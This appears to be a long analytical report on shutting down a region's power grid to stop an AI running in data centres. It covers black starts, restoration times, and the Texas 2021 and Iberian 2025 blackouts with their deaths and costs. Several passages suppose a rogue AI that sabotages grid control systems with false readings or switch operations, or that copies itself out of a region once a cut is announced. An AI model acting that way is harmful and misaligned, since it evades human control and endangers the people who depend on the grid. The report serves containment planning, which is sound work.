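The effects were larger in some places. On February 19, loss of power caused 77 percent of the processing failures in the Haynesville gas field, on the Texas-Louisiana border. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

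The outages hardly affected pipelines, though, because most had compressors that ran on gas, spare compressors and backup power. A regional power cut is therefore less promising against AI sites that generate their own electricity from piped gas, since the gas would probably keep flowing unless the wells or processing plants that supplied it also lost power. If those were inside the region, the cut could reduce the gas supply to both the AI site and power plants far outside the region.

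Officials could exempt gas facilities from a regional cut but, as with hospitals, any computers on the same feeders would keep running.

### A collapse compared with a deliberate cut

Some people waited as long as four days for power in both 2003 and 2021, but mainly for different reasons. In 2003 operators had to restart power plants and reconnect the dead areas piece by piece. In Texas the grid kept running, and the cuts lasted as long as the shortage of generation. If the Texas grid had collapsed, recovery could have taken much longer, partly because the cold had disabled some of the plants that ERCOT relied on for a black start, which is restarting a grid after a total shutdown.

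Operators can restore power quickly when the grid is still running, as brief cuts in the neighbouring states showed. At 6:40 p.m. on February 16, MISO cut off customers using 700 megawatts in its southern area. It ordered the first of them restored 70 minutes later and the rest by 8:41 p.m., once demand had dropped and more generation had returned.

This is a strong argument for disconnecting a region gradually, if officials ever decide to disconnect one. As long as the surrounding grid stays up, operators can restore power from the region's edges as soon as inspectors allow. If they cut power too fast and the surrounding grid collapses, the region will stay dark until that grid recovers, even if the inspectors finish on the first day.

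For residents, though, a cut meant to reach every machine in a region would be harsher than the Texas cuts, because it would give up most of the protection for essential services. In Texas, utilities tried to keep power on at hospitals, police stations and water plants. They still could not prevent a water crisis, in which more than 14 million people were told to boil their water because pipes had burst and power outages had lowered the pressure.

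### Effects beyond the intended boundary

The sudden loss of a neighbour's demand can cause a blackout, as it did in Detroit in 2003. Just after 4:10 p.m., Detroit's generators were straining to help supply Cleveland and Toledo. When the lines to Toledo disconnected, that demand vanished and the generators sped up. The frequency in Detroit rose to almost 61.7 hertz, and several large plants disconnected. Within a few seconds Detroit went from having too much power to having too little, the frequency fell by about 2 hertz per second, and the city blacked out.

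A planned cut would start from much better conditions than Detroit had in 2003, when its voltage was already collapsing as it lost the lines to Toledo. But the danger is the same as in the worked example, where surplus power forces plants off the grid and their loss causes a shortage.

The rest of the eastern grid fared far better, and most customers there kept their power. When the Northeast separated, plants to the south and west had a surplus of about 3,700 megawatts, which they had been sending to the Northeast. Frequency stood at 60.3 hertz. The surplus was small compared with the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the blackout area because that area had been generating most of its own electricity, and its plants shut down too. The effect of a cut on neighbouring regions may depend more on how much power was crossing the boundary just beforehand than on the size of the region cut off.

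Power also passes through one region on its way to another. On February 16, 2021, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from North Dakota to northern Texas, was importing electricity from the east across MISO's lines. When MISO lost a 345,000-volt line at 6:10 a.m., it had to reduce these imports by about 4,300 megawatts to keep its own network stable. The Southwest Power Pool then cut off 2,718 megawatts of its own customers' demand and reduced its exports to Texas, which was already cutting off millions of people.

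Officials who shut down a region's transmission lines could cause the same kind of shortage hundreds of miles away. To avoid this, operators would have to keep the main lines through the blacked-out area running and open only the switches that feed local customers. That would take longer, and they would have to separately disconnect each data center that has its own transmission connection.

Texas has an advantage here because only a few controllable direct-current links connected its grid to any other, so a frequency disturbance would stay mostly within the state. But Texas could import little more than 1,000 megawatts over all of those links, so it got little outside help in 2021. MISO and the Southwest Power Pool together brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east and needed only brief cuts. If a regional disconnection in Texas went wrong, the rest of the state would have to recover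 largely on its own.

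## Restarting a dead grid: plans, tests and recovery times

Operators need a black start when no live grid is close enough to restore power from the edges of the blacked-out region, for example because a regional cut has unintentionally brought down neighbouring grids. Testimony to the Senate Energy Committee described black-start plants as rarely used but critical in that situation.

### From one generator to a whole grid

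Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. A black-start plant has its own supply, such as a diesel generator that starts a larger generator. In ERCOT's *Black Start Procedure* (2025), the black-start plant then sends power to a nearby "next-start" plant. Together the two plants energize more lines, supply a few customers and start more plants.

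Energizing the first lines is delicate because a long line with almost nothing connected to it raises the voltage. In its restoration manual, PJM (2026) tells operators to leave capacitors off until about 40 percent of demand is back, and to switch on reactors, which lower the voltage.

The plants also need customers, since a generator runs unstably with too little demand to supply. But each new group of customers slows the machines, and on a small grid the effect is large. During a restart, PJM keeps the frequency between 59.75 and 61 hertz and raises it slightly above 60 before adding demand. Its rule of thumb for a small island is that disconnecting 6 percent of demand raises the frequency by 1 hertz. If adding demand has the opposite effect, an island running at 60.1 hertz can take on about 2 percent more before it reaches the lower limit:

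(60.1 − 59.75) × 6 percent ≈ 2 percent

If each block of restored demand is limited to 2 percent of what an island already serves, an island serving 400 megawatts can add 8 megawatts at a time, or one typical feeder. The blocks can get bigger as the island grows. Operators would need 128 blocks to get from 400 megawatts to 5,000, which would take nearly 11 hours at five minutes per block. They can sometimes go faster, because generators raise their output as demand arrives, but they also have to wait for more plants to start.

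Each island must be able to survive the loss of its largest generator. If the remaining generators have to cover that loss, an island with two equal plants can use only half its capacity, while one with ten can use 90 percent. This is one reason to join islands as soon as they are stable. Building several islands at once also keeps a mistake in one from bringing down the others.

To join two islands, operators adjust the smaller one until its frequency and voltage closely match the larger one's. If one runs at 60.05 hertz and the other at 59.95, their cycles drift in and out of step every ten seconds. Operators must close the switch between the islands when the cycles line up, because closing it at the wrong moment sends a damaging surge of current through the generators.

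When restarting its grid, PJM puts power stations ahead of households. It aims to get outside power to nuclear stations within four hours so that they can stay safely shut down. It also meets requests for power to start other plants before reconnecting more customers. Some homes will get electricity early because a nearby generator needs something to supply.

### Why demand comes back higher

Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. After a long outage, every house is too warm or too cold, so these appliances all switch on together when power returns. Engineers call the extra demand cold load pick-up, and *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (2018) attributes it to this loss of diversity in timing.

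Suppose 3,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt air conditioner that normally runs a third of the time. About 1,000 are then running at any moment, drawing 3 megawatts. When power returns after a day-long outage, all 3,000 start at once and draw 9 megawatts, until the houses cool and the air conditioners go back to running at different times. The engineer Pahwa estimated total demand after an outage at two to five times normal, in some cases for several hours.

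The 8-megawatt feeder in the calculation above might therefore draw 16 to 40 megawatts at first, far too much for a small island, so operators would have to connect it in sections. Even a fully working neighbouring grid could not resupply a whole region at once. If demand briefly tripled in a region that normally uses 5,000 megawatts, it would reach 15,000, so operators would have to spread the reconnection over many hours.

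### Batteries and telephones

Substations have batteries that power their switches, remote controls and protective relays when the grid is dead. A British engineering rule, the Energy Networks Association's *Substation Black Start Resilience* (2012), requires core substations to last at least 72 hours without grid power. The figure comes from Exercise Phoenix, a 2006 review in which the government and the electricity industry concluded that restoring supplies might take that long.

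Modern electronic relays drain these batteries faster than the mechanical relays they replaced. Once the batteries are flat, the substation can't detect a fault or disconnect it. Operators must then either send crews to recharge the batteries or energize the lines without full protection, which risks lives and equipment. Deep discharge can also ruin a battery. If the batteries that power the remote controls fail, crews have to visit each substation to see which switches are open and operate them by hand.

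Those crews need to talk to the control room, and many mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery power. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's high-voltage grid, lists live measurements, status information and voice links among the things a restart needs. PJM's operators can fall back on radio and satellite phones.

Utilities can make the battery last longer than 72 hours. The British rule lets automatic equipment disconnect most or all of the relays after two or three hours without power, which saves the battery for the restart. But this usually depends on the remote controls staying on.

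### Deadlines and drills

According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. The operator has until December 31, 2026 to put the arrangements in place. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* says the operator will meet that date in all seven regions, with the industry's cooperation.

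The standard requires the capability to restore power within a set time, but recovery from a real collapse could still take longer. The battery rule covers only 72 hours, and some customers may wait until the fifth day to be reconnected, so their substations would need power sooner to keep the batteries charged.

North American rules require each transmission operator to have an approved restoration plan but set no comparable deadline for reconnecting customers. PJM trains its operators on the plan every year and includes them in restoration exercises. Since 2003 it has also required the plan to work without help from neighbouring grids.

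### What tests of black-start plants have found

ERCOT chooses its black-start plants every three years and pays them to be ready. According to FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), each plant must show every year that it can start on its own. Every three years it must show that it can energize a line and supply customers steadily, and every five years that it can start the largest motor at the next plant.

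The study found weaknesses that would matter in a real blackout. One owner's plant could not start on its backup oil without first burning natural gas. Another plant needed outside electricity to start, although it could draw this from more than one grid. One owner needed 7 to 20 days to replace the oil it had used.

The largest weakness is that the gas supply depends on electricity, which also caused trouble in 2021. Most black-start plants in Texas burn gas, and few of the wells and processing plants that supply it have backup power. ERCOT found in simulations that it had enough black-start plants, but it assumed that gas would keep flowing. For contracts from 2024 onward, ERCOT planned to require plants to keep enough backup fuel on site to run at full output for 72 hours, though it could exempt plants if too few qualified.

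Other regions have similar gaps. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 black-start units in the eastern United States had outages, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025). Only three of the 11 regional coordinators it surveyed set a minimum for backup fuel, and those minimums ranged from 12 to 16 hours of running time.

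Utilities in a federal study used the results of more ambitious tests to correct their plans and computer models, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. But nobody can rehearse a whole restart, because that would mean cutting off customers.

When South Australia's grid collapsed in September 2016, both of the state's contracted black-start services failed. At one, a small generator ran but could not start the larger machine. At the other, the emergency diesel generator broke down. Operators restarted the grid with power from neighbouring Victoria.

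### Texas in February 2021

Shortly after the Texas freeze, ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, told its board that six of the 13 primary black-start plants had outages lasting 4 to 127 hours. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) reported that a former head of the state regulator called this "just a shock".

FERC and NERC found that 82 percent of the 28 primary and alternate black-start units had an outage, ran at reduced output or failed to start at some point during the freeze. Fuel problems affected 39 percent of the units and frozen equipment affected 18 percent. Some units had both problems.

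However, those problems did not all happen at once. At about 1:45 a.m. on February 15, when the grid was closest to collapse, six of the 28 units were wholly or partly unavailable. They accounted for 14 percent of the black-start capacity, so a restart could probably have begun. It might have stalled later, as more units froze or ran short of gas.

Estimates of how long a full restart would have taken vary widely. Magness told the board it could take weeks, or longer in bad conditions. Days earlier, he had said that blackouts "could have occurred for months" (The Texas Tribune, 2021). An energy analyst told the Tribune that the damage from an uncontrolled collapse could take months to repair. ERCOT's 2025 description of its plan gives "multiple days to weeks".

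None of these officials published a calculation. The estimate of months seems to depend on serious damage to equipment, which many large blackouts have not caused. An estimate of weeks is more plausible for the Texas storm. Even a perfect restart would have left Texas short of power, because the cold had disabled so many ordinary power plants.

### How long real collapses have lasted

The times below are approximate and come mostly from announcements by governments and grid operators, who often count a grid as restored before every home has power.

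| Collapse | Cause | Serious damage | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, September 2003 | Lines from Switzerland failed after one touched a tree | None reported | 18 hours, with Sicily last |
| South Australia, September 2016 | Tornadoes hit transmission lines, then wind farms cut their output | Yes, to transmission towers | 8 hours for most customers; two weeks for the last |
| Argentina and Uruguay, June 2019 | A line fault, with automatic controls wrongly set | None reported | 14 hours for nearly everyone |
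| Pakistan, January 2023 | Voltage swings as plants came on in the morning | None reported | 22 hours |
| Cuba, October 2024 | The largest power plant failed during a fuel shortage | Worn-out plants, then a hurricane | 4 days, with repeated collapses |
| Chile, February 2025 | Faulty protective controls disconnected a major line | None reported | Over 90 percent of homes by the next morning |
| Cuba, March 2025 | A fault at a Havana substation | Local | 2 days |
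| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | A rapid rise in voltage | None reported | 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, for the high-voltage grid |
| Cuba, March 2026 | A severe fuel shortage; the trigger was unclear at first | None reported | More than a day |

Grids with intact equipment and enough working plants recovered within about a day. This suggests that if the Texas grid collapsed in mild weather, it could take far less than weeks to restart. Chile is a useful comparison because its grid also has little connection to its neighbours. But Chile's grid is several times smaller than the Texas grid and has many hydroelectric plants, which need little power to start.

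Damage can stretch the recovery enormously. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's network in 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months.

Cuba's grid recovered slowly mainly because it had too little spare generation. In October 2024, operators restored part of the grid and lost it again several times, because the failure of one plant could bring down everything they had reconnected. The government kept rationing power even after the whole national grid was reconnected.

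### Would a planned shutdown restart faster?

A planned regional cut would have advantages over an accidental blackout. Operators could shut plants down in order, which avoids most of the damage a collapse can cause. They could call in extra crews, fill fuel tanks and decide beforehand which feeders to reconnect first. They could also choose a mild day, when heaters and air conditioners would add less to the surge in demand as power returns.

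Opening only the feeder switches would speed up the restart most and would also protect neighbouring regions from shortages. Operators would not need a black start, the substation batteries would stay charged, and the remote controls would keep working. The main limit on the operators' speed would be the surge in demand.

If the substations do lose power, much of the advantage disappears when officials keep it off for days. Restoration plans assume that operators begin at once. In the earlier example of data centers with four days of backup and a day of verification, the restart would begin on day five, two days longer than Britain's substation batteries are designed to last. Large steam plants would have gone cold, and a cold plant takes many hours longer to start than a hot one. In winter the black-start plants would also be exposed to the cold, and NERC found no clear criteria for how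 long they can be exposed before they need extra protection.

Planning would not remove the wait to restart nuclear plants, which PJM puts at 24 to 48 hours after a controlled shutdown. A reactor also needs two independent outside power sources and a stable grid frequency before it can start, so it can't help in the early stages of restoring the grid.

An AI still active in the utilities' computers would be a much greater problem. A false frequency reading could lead operators to add too much demand, and opening the wrong switch could black out an isolated section of the grid that had taken hours to restore.

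In December 2015, hackers opened switches at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. They restored power within about six hours, but the national grid was still running. After a full collapse, crews working by hand would have to coordinate every new block of demand with the generators by telephone and radio.

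## Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: recovery, deaths and costs

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The weather was mild and no storm or war had damaged the network, so operators could start restoring the grid within minutes. This is close to the best recovery officials could hope for if a regional power cut accidentally brought down the grids around it.

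A panel of 49 experts, mainly from grid operators and regulators, investigated the collapse for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026. The evidence is unusually good, although *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the panel struggled to get high-quality data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies.

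### A collapse caused by high voltage

The blackout was the first in Europe to begin with too much voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Many large blackouts begin instead with overloaded lines or a shortage of power.

Lightly loaded transmission lines raise the voltage, and power plants hold it down by absorbing reactive power. In the half hour before the collapse, power and frequency swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings, partly by connecting extra lines and reducing Spain's exports to France. But these steps also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

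Spain had few quick ways to bring the voltage back down. Its solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants missed their targets for absorbing it. Operators also had reactors, devices that lower voltage, but had to connect them manually. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

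At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada disconnected, which removed 355 megawatts of generation. Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts across five provinces followed almost at once. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to prevent damage. Within 27 seconds of the Granada failure, both grids had shut down completely. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

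Automatic load shedding began as the frequency fell, but it couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps a grid that is short of power, but it doesn't lower high voltage and can raise it further by leaving the lines even more lightly loaded.

Regional disconnection would carry the same risk, and operators would have almost no time to react once plants began to disconnect. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026). It would be safer to connect the reactors before opening the first switch, and to find out beforehand the voltage at which each nearby plant disconnects.

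### Two ways to restart

Spain at first relied mainly on power from its neighbours to restart its grid, while Portugal had to begin with its own plants. All times below are in Spanish time, and most come from a chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published 11 days after the blackout.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 p.m. | A first line from France is live again |
| 1:04 p.m. | The link with Morocco is live again |
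| By 1:30 p.m. | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 1:35 p.m. | A second connection to France opens, in the east |
| 3:30 p.m. | Spain has eight separate islands running |
| 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. | Portugal's two black-start plants start, after failed attempts |
| 6:36 p.m. | A first line connects Spain and Portugal |
| 9:35 p.m. | A second line connects them, in the south |
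| About 11 p.m. | Spain has about half its demand back |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| About 4 a.m. | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 7 a.m. | Spain has 99.95 percent of its demand back |

France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). Together that was only about 11 percent of the demand Spain had lost, but it let operators restore the grid outward from live lines and start other plants. Gas-fired plants eventually produced about 12,000 megawatts, and hydroelectric plants also played a large part.

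Portugal asked its two black-start plants to start at 12:35 and 12:43 p.m., according to PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout*. One was a hydroelectric station at Castelo do Bode and the other a gas-fired plant near Porto. The first successful start took about three and a half hours and the second nearly five, so Portugal spent almost a third of its recovery without a working black-start plant. The panel has since recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years, Digital Substation reported.

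Once the plants were running, operators at first reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. At five minutes per step, Portugal would have needed about four days to reconnect 5,900 megawatts this way. But operators could take larger steps as the powered islands grew, and the first line from Spain sped up the reconnection. Portugal finished about eight hours after its first plant started.

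Texas would probably have to restart more like Portugal than Spain, but without a much larger neighbour to send help by evening.

Spain also had setbacks. Its nuclear regulator, CSN, found in its *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) that operators had to repeat restoration steps many times because their procedures assumed a local recovery rather than a nationwide blackout. Some restored lines also failed again. The report covers seven reactors at five sites. Four were running and shut down automatically, and the other three were already off.

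The nuclear sites were without outside power for 5 to 15 hours, longer than the four hours PJM aims for. During that time, diesel generators powered the reactors' safety systems. One generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, but another took over. None of the reactors helped restart the grid.

### How long customers waited

Roughly half of Spain's electricity demand was still unmet around ten and a half hours after the collapse, although official accounts often say the blackout lasted about ten hours. Earlier, at 8:35 p.m., the grid operator's head of operations had said that 35.1 percent of demand was restored, according to Primicias' *Apagón en España* (2025).

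Ten hours is a fair average, though. If the share of demand restored rose steadily between the known points, the average wait works out as follows:

| Period | Length | Average share of demand still off | Contribution to the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:33 to 8:35 p.m. | 8.0 hours | 82.5 percent | 6.6 hours |
| 8:35 to 11 p.m. | 2.4 hours | 57 percent | 1.4 hours |
| 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 8.0 hours | 24.5 percent | 2.0 hours |

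Ten hours of 25,638 megawatts comes to about 256,000 megawatt-hours of unserved energy in Spain. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because people use less electricity at night.

The time it took to restore power varied widely from place to place. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, listed parts of Andalusia among the first areas to get power back, at around 5 p.m. Yet satellite images showed the region still mostly dark in the early hours of the next morning. Some rural areas went without power for 10 to 18 hours, and a few for up to 24, according to The Olive Press (2026). An official announcement can make a whole region look recovered when only one of its substations has power again.

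Even when almost half of Spain's electricity supply was back, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said the grid operator could not be certain when service would return to normal, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces that "almost 50% of the national electricity supply* (2025).

### Phones, transport, water and hospitals

Mobile phones worked only while the nearest mast had battery or generator power. Networks became overloaded or failed, and in some areas people could not reach the emergency number, 112. Landlines were less useful than in the past because fibre-optic lines have been replacing the old copper network. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that none of Spain's regional ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Some crews had no independent way to communicate, and many staff did not know how to use the older radios.

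The authorities sent no mass text alert, and patchy networks would have kept one from reaching many people. In a planned cut, officials would need to send instructions before switching off the power, because many people would be unreachable soon afterwards.

Traffic lights went out, causing many minor accidents and delaying ambulances. Most filling stations could not pump fuel, and firefighters had to free people from lifts. In Asturias, emergency calls fell slightly, perhaps because people could not get through, so the number of calls may understate how many people needed help.

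Electric trains stopped where they were. Rescuers evacuated 35,000 passengers, according to Offshore Technology. One train carrying 160 passengers from Vitoria to Madrid stood still for more than ten hours, according to 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). Most trains were still not running the next morning, even though the grid could meet virtually all demand, according to Reuters' *Spain's power generation nearly back to normal after Monday blackout* (2025). In Catalonia, commuter trains stopped again that morning because the power supply was unstable.

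Shops had trouble taking payments because card terminals and cash machines need both electricity and a network connection. Shops that stayed open could still take cash. Water was a smaller problem than it had been in Texas. Madrid's water company kept its network supplied, although buildings that pump water to their upper floors could lose pressure there.

Hospitals ran on generators, and many kept their scanners and patient records working. But Castro-Delgado and colleagues also found that many hospitals and ambulance bases lacked stable generators or adequate access to fuel. Emergency departments had to take in patients who relied on electrical equipment at home. Home oxygen machines usually have no battery, and portable ones run for only two to eight hours. Many patients had spare oxygen cylinders, but these varied in size.

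Portugal's grid operator, REN, planned to reconnect hospitals, security forces, airports and railways first, according to its *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025). But it had to begin with the areas around its two black-start plants.

Morocco World News reported that the blackout also severely disrupted Orange's internet service in Morocco, although the Moroccan grid was working well enough to send power to Spain.

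### Data centers kept running

Large commercial data centers in both countries generally switched to generators and stayed online, according to statements at the time from their operators and the Spanish industry association. Spain's nuclear regulator also ran its own generator for as long as it was needed, and its computer systems worked without significant disruption.

Internet traffic nevertheless fell by 90 percent in Portugal and 80 percent in Spain, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare quoted in Offshore Technology. The drop mostly reflects people losing their connections, since Cloudflare measures requests from users. An official who saw such a drop after a deliberate cut might think the AI had stopped when its servers were still running.

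A data center with the 12 hours of fuel that the Uptime Institute requires would have outlasted the average outage in Spain. Sites in the areas that waited longest for power might have needed a fuel delivery while most filling stations were closed. A regional cut of this length would probably stop office servers and home computers without backup power, but few large data centers.

### Deaths attributed to the blackout

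Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. In Galicia, an elderly couple and their son died of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator indoors to power medical equipment, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026). A woman in Madrid died in a fire started by a candle. The others in Spain died after their home ventilators or oxygen machines failed. In Portugal, a 77-year-old died when a ventilator's battery ran out before help arrived.

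By this account, seven of the eight deaths were in homes where someone depended on electrical medical equipment. Castro-Delgado and colleagues recommend keeping an up-to-date list of such homes. Officials planning a cut could save lives by using such a list to send batteries or move patients beforehand.

Spanish media counted ten deaths. Neither figure is likely to include, for example, a patient whose heart attack became fatal because the ambulance was late.

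### Estimates of excess deaths

Two studies estimated excess deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily monitoring system. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model for both countries that accounted for temperature, public holidays and the effects of COVID-19. Brackets show 95 percent uncertainty ranges.

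| | García-García and colleagues | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, day of the blackout | −20 (−80 to 40) | 14 (−59 to 80) |
| Spain, first three days | 147 (−35 to 330) | 167 (28 to 300) |
| Spain, first seven days | Not estimated | 72 (−202 to 319) |
| Portugal, first three days | Not estimated | 6 (−65 to 73) |

The two estimates for the first three days in Spain are close, but they don't independently confirm each other because both count largely the same deaths. The studies differ mainly in how strongly they support a real increase. García-García and colleagues' range includes zero, and they note that comparable increases occurred in earlier years without a blackout. Their three-day total ranked twelfth among the 162 periods they compared, so roughly one ordinary period in 14 would be about as bad.

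The timing of the deaths is also ambiguous. Neither study found a clear increase on April 28, and the extra deaths appeared on the following two days. Some people may have died of delayed effects, such as those of missed treatment. Others may have died during the blackout but not been found or recorded until later.

The studies also differ on which group had the clearest increase in deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over, with 98 extra deaths, while García-García and colleagues found it among people aged 65 to 84, with 94. This makes it hard to say which older people officials should protect first.

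Over the whole week, the excess in Spain was no longer clear, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer people died later in the week. Or the extra days may have added random variation that hid a real increase. The range is consistent with either explanation.

The blackout could plausibly have killed well over 100 people in Spain, or not many more than the official seven. It would be wrong to treat 167 as a count of these deaths, or seven as the full toll.

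### What the blackout cost

The main early estimates of the cost to Spain differ by a factor of about 11, partly because they measure different things. Spain's economy produces about €4.4 billion of goods and services a day.

CaixaBank's research department gave the lowest estimate, about €400 million, or 9 percent of a day's output. The estimate relied on payment data, which showed spending down by about a third on the day of the blackout. Card payments are quick to measure, but they are a poor measure of losses from halted factory production or spoiled food.

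The employers' federation CEOE estimated the lost economic activity at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of a year's output, and warned that some industrial plants would need days to restart. It represents businesses that had suffered losses, so it had some reason to choose a high figure, but it also had better access to those businesses than a bank looking at card payments.

The investment bank RBC estimated the cost at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion, equal to half a day to a full day of output. The top of that range seems too high for lost output, because part of the working day was over when the power failed, some businesses had generators, and much of the lost work could be done later.

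The hardest part to measure is how much activity people recovered later. Someone could buy a washing machine on Wednesday instead of Monday, but a restaurant could not make up the dinners it missed. A refinery may lose more than a day of production because restarting it is slow. The oil company Repsol later put its loss at about €175 million, which is hard to reconcile with a national total of only €400 million.

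A permanent loss of the whole €1.6 billion would have reduced Spain's output for the quarter by about 0.4 percent. The first official estimate showed the economy growing by 0.7 percent that quarter, slightly faster than in the previous one. This is consistent with people making up much of the lost activity, but doesn't prove that they did, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without the blackout.

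These early estimates also left out the cost of running the grid more cautiously afterwards. In May, Red Eléctrica spent more on keeping the system secure, which raised wholesale electricity prices, according to BBVA Research's *Spain* (2025). After a deliberate cut, operators might be just as cautious, especially if they suspected an AI was still inside their control systems.

The blackout left roughly 250,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, so the estimates work out to between €1,600 and €18,000 per megawatt-hour. Anyone using the Iberian blackout to price a regional cut could therefore get figures that differ by a factor of about 11, depending on the estimate they chose.

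### Scaling up to a five-day cut

About 45 million people in mainland Spain went without power for an average of about ten hours, or 450 million person-hours in total. A five-day cut to a region of four million people would total 480 million person-hours. If harm depended only on person-hours, the two would cause about the same number of deaths and cost about the same amount of money.

The five-day cut would probably be much worse than the April blackout, because most people in Spain got their power back before their reserves ran out. Hospitals had to start their generators, but few had to keep them fuelled for days. Households could eat the food they already had. The weather was mild, so losing heating or air conditioning was seldom dangerous. By the third day of a longer cut, fuel deliveries and water pumping would matter far more than they did in Spain, and a heatwave or cold spell could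 cause many more deaths.

Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at once, so there were few places nearby to send patients or borrow generators from. If only one region lost power, ambulances could take people on ventilators to hospitals outside it, and many healthy residents could leave.

Even a brief power cut would cause some of the harm. People on home ventilators were in danger within hours, and so were families who ran generators indoors. A public warning a day ahead could prevent many of those deaths, but an AI that follows the news would also see it and have a day to copy itself out of the region.

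## Mortality studies of large blackouts

Officials confirmed seven deaths from Spain's blackout, while the statistical estimate is about 167. Such a gap is typical of large blackouts, and much of it comes from the method of counting, so anyone who uses past blackouts to predict the toll of a regional power cut needs to know how the deaths were counted.

### Two ways of counting

A certified count adds up the deaths that doctors, coroners and medical examiners have individually attributed to an event. The Texas Department of State Health Services asks them to fill in a disaster form within 24 hours of the death if possible, according to its *Disaster-Related Mortality Surveillance*. The department uses federal definitions, under which a direct death is caused by the force of the disaster itself, such as freezing in a cold spell, and an indirect death is caused by the conditions the disaster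 creates, such as poisoning by generator fumes. There is also a "possible" category for uncertain cases.

An excess-death estimate compares all deaths with the expected number, so nobody has to decide why any particular person died.

Suppose a city of one million people normally has 50 deaths in two days, 12 of them from heart attacks. During a two-day outage, three people die from generator fumes, one dies when a ventilator stops, and 18 die from heart attacks instead of 12. The certified count will probably be four, because no doctor can tell which six of the 18 heart attacks would not have happened with the power on. The city has had 60 deaths instead of 50, so the excess is 10.

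The excess is a net figure, so it would fall to eight if the outage also kept people off the roads and prevented two fatal crashes. Certified counts are better for learning how people die, and they may be the only usable evidence for small outages, where chance variation in deaths can hide the excess. Excess deaths give a better estimate of the full toll when an outage affects many millions of people.

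### New York City in 2003

City health officials attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to ABC7 New York. *Lights Out*, by Anderson and Bell, estimated about 90 excess deaths.

Anderson and Bell (2012) used New York City's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to model how many deaths to expect on a given day, allowing for the weather, the season, the day of the week and long-term trends. They then compared the expected number with the actual deaths on August 14 and 15, 2003, during the blackout. Accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than expected, with a 95 percent uncertainty range of 28 to 287 percent. Deaths from all other causes, mainly disease, were 25 percent higher, with a range of 12 to 41 percent.

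Accidental deaths rose by a larger percentage, but accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths. ABC7 New York gives the overall increase as 28 percent. Together, the three percentages imply that roughly 80 of the 90 extra deaths were not accidental.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, whereas in Spain the increase faded within the week. The blackout therefore did more than bring forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days.

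Heat is another possible explanation, since temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit, but researchers found stronger health effects during the blackout than on other summer days that were just as hot. Hospital admissions for respiratory disease rose sharply, especially among older people, women and patients with chronic bronchitis, while admissions for heart and kidney disease did not. Better-off people were more likely than poorer people to need hospital care, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary hot days, perhaps because they had lost the air conditioning that usually protects them.

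In the same comparison, deaths and respiratory admissions rose two- to eightfold. That is hard to reconcile with the 28 percent estimate, because a doubling of deaths across the city would have meant more than 300 extra deaths in two days. The larger increases probably apply to particular groups of patients.

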